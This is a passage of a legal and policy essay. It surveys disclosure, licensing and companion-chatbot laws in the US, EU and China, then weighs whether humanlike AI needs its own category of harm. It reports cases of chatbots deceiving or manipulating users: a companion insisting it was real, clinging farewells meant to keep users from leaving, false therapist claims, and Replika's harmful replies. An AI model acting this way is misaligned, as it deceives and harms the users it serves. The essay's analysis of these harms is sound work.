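Legislators have mostly targeted three practices: hiding that the speaker is a machine, claiming a professional licence, and simulating social life. This table lists the main rules, except the licensing provisions and China's rules.

| Rule | Start | What it targets | Must anyone intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | 2019 | Bots that hide their nature to sell things or sway votes | Yes |
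| Utah, AI disclosure law | 2024 | Not admitting to AI when a consumer asks | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that do serious harm | Partly |
| Maine, chatbot law | 2025 | Chatbots that a reasonable consumer could take for human | No |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Companions without regular notices | No |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companions that could pass for human, with extra duties for minors | No |
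| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | AI that does not make itself known | No |
| Washington, companion law | 2027 | Companions without regular notices, or that claim to be human | No |
| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Simulated sociality with minors | No |

### Hiding the machine

California's SB 1001 comes closest to the traditional definition of deception. It applies to someone who uses a bot online with the intent to mislead another person about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot escapes liability. The Zurich researchers deliberately hid their bots, but they sold nothing and supported no candidate, so such a law would not have covered them even if every reader had been in California.

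Later laws dropped the intent requirement. Utah's rule requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose it when someone clearly asks, and people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk interactions. Disclosure on request helps a person who has begun to wonder, as Thongbue Wongbandue had, but not the woman at the hair salon, who had no reason to ask.

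Maine uses an objective test. A business may not use a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless it gives a clear and conspicuous notice. Nobody has to prove that the business intended to deceive or that any customer was fooled. The weakness of this test is that a notice good enough for a reasonable consumer can still leave others misled, such as people who don't read notices or whose judgment is impaired by a stroke.

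Article 50 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, whoever uses it, and protects everyone who interacts with the system, not only customers. A program that telephoned a salon in the EU would therefore have to identify itself as AI to the person who answered.

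The Act's main exception covers cases in which the artificial origin is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This is consistent with the persuasion experiment, where nearly everyone recognised the chatbot and the label made no measurable difference. But what is obvious to a circumspect person may not be obvious to a child or a confused man. The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, so the Court of Justice will ultimately decide how far the exception goes.

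Article 50 also covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI to produce such text must disclose that they did, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can easily meet both conditions. An anonymous account that posts invented testimony probably could not, even if its owner read every comment first, because nobody has openly taken responsibility for what it posts.

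The 2026 amendments left the duty to inform people largely unchanged. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amending act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. The act postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, but Article 50 began to apply on 2 August as planned. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output in machine-readable form.

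In the United States, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by 1 September. The paper lists those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington as starting in 2027. All twelve laws require disclosure and a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most exempt chatbots that serve only business purposes, so a shop's chatbot that a customer mistakes for a human clerk is left to laws like Maine's.

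The twelve differ in how often a user must see the notice. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that Article 47 of New York's General Business Law requires it at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Washington also set the interval at three hours. California's SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, but minors must always get one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), minors must also get periodic reminders that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break.

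Washington's law also forbids companion chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Such a ban addresses the Big sis Billie case better than another notice would. The "AI" label under her name might satisfy a disclosure rule even if the chatbot kept insisting that it was real, but a ban on the claim would cover "I'm REAL" regardless of the label. The ban might also cover the same line in a love story the user had asked for, where it would mislead nobody.

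### Claims to a licence

Someone who knows she is talking to a program can still believe it is qualified to treat her. Several of the companion laws therefore prohibit providers from programming or permitting their chatbots to claim to be mental health professionals. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight further state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, beginning with those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Colorado extends the principle to other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers.

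These rules are the easiest to apply. Whether a chatbot holds a licence has a definite answer, unlike whether it cares, and the transcript shows whether it claimed to hold one. The word "permitting" also covers credentials that a model makes up, because a company cannot defend itself by showing that no employee wrote the claim. But the rules apply only to claims about titles, so they don't stop a chatbot from giving the same bad advice without mentioning a licence.

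### Simulated sociality

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act could in principle cover a companion that exploits affection. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be either the technique's objective or its effect, and the Act's recitals add that nobody need have intended the harm. A companion that talked a lonely man out of his savings might meet the threshold of significant harm, but a clinging reply that keeps someone online for another minute would fall well short of it. The 2026 amendments left this ban in place and, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, added two prohibited practices.

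China has regulated human-like interaction services as a class since 15 July 2026. The draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025 combined notices with limits on the relationship between user and service. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, and they had to remind users to take a break after two hours. Companion services also could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. This last provision addresses the attempts to keep users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and a regulator could check compliance by trying to end a conversation.

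New York has gone furthest in regulating what a chatbot may express. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 48 of the General Business Law. It prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Some concern content, such as promoting self-harm or sexually explicit material. Others concern the relationship:

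- suggesting that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

One of the twelve features is being deceptive to minors about the companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". An output counts as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. This definition is broader than both the intentional and the functional accounts of deception, because it requires neither intent nor anyone actually coming to believe something false. It is also almost the reverse of the European test for what is obvious, which uses a careful person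 as its standard.

The Act is also written on the assumption that the machine feels nothing. A philosopher who thinks this is unsettled could still accept the rule for children, on the ground that a company should not assert feelings it cannot establish. The Act's treatment of fiction is harder to justify. The first prohibition covers suggestions that the companion is a "real or fictional" character who is human, so a chatbot that played Juliet for a fifteen-year-old's homework might break the law even if the student understood that it was playing a part.

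Critics have found more examples, including two from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, that Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut chocolate bar the next, the rule on old information might prevent the chatbot from warning them. The second example is more serious because the rule applies even if the company remembers the allergy only to keep the child safe.

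Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC complained of "vague language" and argued that child safety should not cut young people off from tools that help them learn. The Act exempts chatbots for customer service and technical or research assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so general-purpose assistants are not exempt. The Act will also affect adults, because an operator may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and a user's own statement that she is an adult is not enough.

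Other states put more weight on what a company could have foreseen or prevented. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. A company can prepare for a rule like California's by keeping good records. New York's law covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and Brinsa notes that a single unexpected sentence might be enough to break it. Since nobody can fully predict what a language model will write, companies may stop offering companions to minors, which some supporters of the law would welcome.

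### Enforcement

Most of these rules are too new to have produced much enforcement. New York's attorney general can seek penalties under the older companion law, and WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the fines will fund suicide prevention. When legislators proposed the stricter law, the Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the older one had been in effect for less than six months and deserved a chance to work. It also opposed letting private individuals sue. The text that Hochul signed lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

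The largest recent action relies on older law. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. Those laws apply to all kinds of products, so the states could sue without a statute on companion chatbots.

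## The case for and against a separate category of harm

If the consumer protection laws behind the eight states' suit against OpenAI are good enough, we may not need a separate category of harm for machines that pass for people or friends.

Stalking is a harm that did need a separate category. Telephoning someone, sending flowers and waiting outside their home are all lawful, so the police could often do little about a man who did them every day. From 1990, American states made the pattern itself an offence. The new offence met three conditions: it covered a wrong that existing offences missed, courts could recognise it by asking whether the conduct was repeated and would frighten a reasonable person, and it allowed a different remedy, since the police no longer had to wait for an assault. A separate category for machines that imitate people would need to meet the same conditions.

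### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for treating the harm as distinct. In the opening, quoted by Crooked Timber (2023), he writes that counterfeiting money has always been a very serious crime because it "undermines the trust on which society depends", and that AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he thought them the most dangerous artifacts in history and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on.

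The comparison points to a loss that fraud does not cover. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged note is a victim of fraud. But if enough forgeries circulate, shopkeepers start to doubt genuine notes, and customers with good money have trouble spending it even though nobody has deceived them. Dennett feared that people would come to doubt one another in the same way. According to an interview with him quoted on the weblog jmason.ie (2026), this would threaten contracts, obligations, and people's ability to assess each other's claims and experiences.

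The comparison with counterfeit money is weaker for people who already know each other. Twenty-dollar notes are interchangeable, so any forgery casts some doubt on them all, but a woman who has known her sister for forty years won't doubt her because there are bots on Reddit. The argument works best for strangers who meet online. Even there, experiments have found distrust of suspicious-looking posts and profiles but not yet a general loss of trust. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay "alarmist".

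The comparison with counterfeit money also doesn't apply to machines that nobody mistakes for people. Film-makers can use clearly marked stage money because it does not weaken the currency, and a companion honestly labelled as a machine is similar. Yet Dennett wanted a total ban, as Danaher notes in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher also found the exact argument hard to work out because Dennett's essay makes so many claims in a short space.

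One of those claims is separate from the comparison with money. In a passage quoted in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), Dennett warns that powerful companies and governments will use these systems to control people by exploiting their "most irresistible fears and anxieties". A company could also do that with a companion labelled as a machine. So the essay contains two arguments, one about trust between people and one about power over users, and only the first depends on anyone mistaking a machine for a person.

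### Harm without a deceiver or a lie

A person who loses money because a model misled them may have no one to accuse of fraud if nobody meant the model to mislead, since fraud depends on what somebody knew.

Supporters of a new category can also point to harm that involves no false statement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI". The user had still begun to worry about what would become of the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and this worry had led them to stop talking to it for a day. The paper connects this distress to the lack of a natural end to a relationship with a program. Other traits it discusses are a company's power to withdraw the product and a companion's tendency to make its user feel protective.

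Knox and colleagues list eleven fundamental harms, one of which is deception. They define it as being led to believe something false by another's "willful misrepresentation", so it would not include an illusion that nobody intended. Other harms they list, such as reduced autonomy and poorer relationships with people, require no false belief. They describe the links they draw between traits and harms as hypotheses for others to test.

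On one view, an artificial companion harms someone who ends up worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. One example of a better design comes from Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected ones died, but some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and left home instead. A companion's story could have a similar happy ending. But this comparison also supports the case against a new category of harm, because American courts already ask in product liability cases whether a safer design was available.

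### Cheap imitation in large numbers

Imitating people is also becoming very easy. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) predicted that scammers would use language models to converse with victims over several exchanges, which at the time still required a human. This would increase the number of victims but not obviously create a new kind of wrong. Email let swindlers reach far more people than post had, and courts still treated their schemes as fraud.

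The number of fakes matters more when they damage something everyone shares. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the biggest disinformation risk from language models is the creation of false "majority opinions". They cite a 2017 US government consultation on net neutrality, in which automated submissions overwhelmed the process. One fake letter would have made no difference, but with enough of them, officials could no longer tell what the public thought, and people who had written their own letters lost some of their influence.

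Low cost therefore strengthens Dennett's argument about trust much more than the argument about attachment, because a single machine companion is enough to isolate a person.

### What existing law already covers

The missing deceiver is less of a problem under American consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, applies a test from the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. ABA's *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a guide from the American Bar Association, sets out its three elements:

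1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The FTC considers it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does or decides.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. According to a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025), it does not have to prove actual injury either.

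Big sis Billie's "I'm REAL" and the address she gave were representations, clearly material to a man who packed a suitcase to visit her. It is harder to say whether a reasonable consumer would have believed them with an "AI" label on the screen. But the FTC's 1983 statement also treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, which makes the case easier to bring. The FTC can also act against omissions, so a sales bot might break the rule even if it never claims to be human.

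Where there is no falsehood, the FTC can use its separate power over unfair practices. Under its statement on unfairness, unjustified injury to consumers can be enough by itself. De Freitas and colleagues think the clinging farewells they recorded fit the FTC's description of dark patterns, designs that obscure, subvert or impair consumers' autonomy. But the injury must be substantial, and one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. An extra minute of chat is not a substantial injury, and the FTC does not ordinarily regard emotional impact alone as enough.

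Product liability has a similar limit. The *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) describes India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019, under which a consumer can claim for emotional distress only if it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property. A man who became clinically depressed after months with an AI companion might qualify, but one who only drifted away from his friends would not.

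US courts have not yet tested much of this. The families who sued Character.AI settled before trial. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that a judge in one case against the company declined to rule that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. It adds that by October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers text written by AI. If courts decide it does, product liability will cover far less than its supporters expect.

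Supporters of a new category can reply that the existing tests miss harm that builds up slowly. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) discusses conversations in which each reply was warm and suitable, but the whole sequence harmed the user through its effect on their beliefs and attachments. Legislators faced the same difficulty with stalking. This is a good objection to rules that apply only when a user mentions suicide, but a weaker one to product liability, because a court can look at six months of conversation together.

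### Where the category would end

A category of harm defined by illusion would be far too large. It would include cinema and car navigation systems that sound like a woman who knows the road, though neither is a plausible case of harm.

Babel and colleagues suggest a narrower boundary. They call humanlike design "anthropomorphic deception", intended or not, when it extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. That definition would cover a machine saying "I'll miss you" but not "turn left", and courts could often apply it by reading transcripts. However, it would also cover a chatbot playing Juliet, which claims to have a self. They do not think that all such deception is unethical, so their definition leaves open which instances do harm.

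*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) likewise found no verdict for or against humanlike design as such. Whether it was acceptable depended on disclosure, context, and whether users knew they were taking part in make-believe.

Opponents of a separate category can also quote Natale, although he sees deception almost everywhere in AI. He says that the acceptability of a deceptive technology depends on its outcomes and implications, not on whether it involves deception. If he is right, it would make sense to sort harms by their outcomes. Existing laws already cover many of these, such as lost money, injury and death.

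The best argument for a separate category is that some outcomes do not fit the existing ones. Natale warns that banal deception may have deeper consequences for society than obvious attempts to deceive. A general loss of trust between strangers would be one such consequence, and nobody could sue over it today.

### How published taxonomies sort these harms

Most researchers who classify the risks of AI have not treated imitation of people as a single kind of harm. Weidinger and colleagues put scams under "malicious uses" and the effects of humanlike chatbots under "human-computer interaction harms". They state that these effects do not require the user to believe the chatbot is human. In their invented example, a chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a fully qualified therapist.

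Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, divide the matter further, with separate chapters on malicious uses, influence, anthropomorphism, appropriate relationships, trust and misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from humanlike AI as a single subject but then sorts the risks into five classes, from mistaken beliefs to effects on institutions.

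*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey. The version published in 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It lists scams under malicious use and emotional dependence under "overreliance and unsafe use", and it records separately whether a risk was intentional. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by cause, 35 per cent were intentional, 35 per cent were unintentional and the rest were unclear. This supports considering intent separately from the kind of harm that resulted.

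No entry in the repository closely matches Dennett's worry. The nearest concerns the pollution of the information ecosystem, but it describes personalised misinformation and "filter bubbles". Dennett feared that people would stop believing real strangers, while people in filter bubbles believe too much of what they read. The omission may mean that researchers have neglected this harm, or only that they consider it speculative. The average framework in the survey covered 8 of the repository's 24 types of risk, so a gap in these lists is weak evidence either way.

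Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, come closest to proposing a new category. They collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that Replika users had shared on Reddit, and classified 29 per cent as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot, mostly with the help of GPT-4o. These are the shares of the harmful excerpts:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
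| Relational transgression | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

Users choose what to post, so the figures do not measure how often Replika behaves like this, but they do show that deception is a small part of what users complain about. "Relational transgression" means breaking the rules of a relationship, and half of it was disregard. When one user wrote that a daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday. Manipulation accounted for only 3.5 per cent of all harmful excerpts. Claims such as "I don't feel like an AI anymore" were classed as misinformation, the same category as a claim that the French Open is a golf tournament.

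From this, Zhang and colleagues propose "relational harm", meaning damage to people's relationships with others or their ability to form them. They did not measure whether Replika's users had suffered this. The idea also comes from research on human couples and families, where controlling and abusive partners do the same kind of damage, so only the cause of the harm is new.

They also describe the AI as a "perpetrator" that is directly responsible when it starts the harmful behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that treating a system as human can shift responsibility away from its developers. A category named after what machines do would carry this risk unless the law made clear that a company is responsible for the harm.

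### Four cases

The proposed category needs a definition before anyone can test it. Suppose it covers any harm caused by a machine's imitation of a person, whether or not anyone intended the harm or believed anything false.

| Case | Fraud | Manipulation | Product liability | Proposed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot runs a romance scam | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, for the model's supplier | Yes |
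| An undisclosed bot persuades people with true claims | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| A labelled companion says it will miss its user | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if the user is injured or ill | Yes |
| Bots become so common that strangers stop trusting each other | No | No | No | Yes |

Romance scams do not need a new category of harm. The criminals intend to take the victim's money through false statements, and they are equally guilty whether or not a program wrote the messages.

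A bot might post on a town's forum in favour of a bypass, using an ordinary name and accurate figures. A reader who changes his mind has good reasons for his new opinion. He is wrong only about who wrote the post, and perhaps about how many of his neighbours want the bypass. This is hardly manipulation, because the bot gave him true facts to weigh. If a construction company ran the bot, the FTC might treat its posts as disguised advertising. The *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* considers whether an advertisement's format misleads people, as well as its claims. But it is limited to commercial speech, so it would not cover a bot run by a campaigner with nothing to sell.

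Even in commerce, it could be hard to show that the bot's identity was material. The reader might have changed his mind anyway, as the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests. He has lost very little, but each such bot gives people in the town slightly more reason to doubt the next post.

The third case depends on why the companion says it will miss its user. If the company kept the line because it stops people from leaving, that looks like manipulation, and regulators could treat it as unfair if the injury were large enough. If the user falls ill, she may have a product liability claim. That leaves the user who knows her companion is a program, has no illness, and gradually stops seeing her friends over two years. People also lose friends to television or golf, and one could argue that the law rightly leaves them alone, but this argument is weaker for a product that asks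 her to stay. Whether she has suffered a harm that somebody should answer for probably depends on comparing her companion with one designed to encourage her to go out, as Knox and colleagues recommend.

The existing categories of harm don't cover the loss of trust between strangers. Nobody has deceived or manipulated a genuine survivor whose story readers now doubt, and he may never have used a chatbot. He also has no one to sue, because thousands of bot owners each did a tiny part of the damage. Laws on pollution and counterfeiting already deal with similar harms, and can penalise the conduct without a particular victim. A rule of this kind for undisclosed bots would be new, but it would follow the same reasoning.

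The proposed category includes all four cases only because its definition mentions the one thing they share. If we set aside the cases that existing law can handle, two kinds of harm remain. One is the gradual isolation of a user who knows she is talking to a machine. The other is the loss of trust between strangers, which undisclosed bots add to and which affects people who may have had nothing to do with the bots.

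A defender of a single category could argue that labelled companions also damage the language people share. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) cites scholars who fear that humanlike technology will devalue language. If millions of people read "I'll miss you" from a program every evening, the words might mean less when a friend says them. This is possible, but decades of love songs do not seem to have weakened "I love you", and nobody has shown that chatbots have this effect.

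The remedies would also differ. If every machine had to identify itself, the survivor's readers would have much less reason to doubt him. That requirement wouldn't help the woman, who already knows from the label that her companion is a machine. She might be helped by rules about how a companion responds when she says she is going out, though these would not help the survivor.
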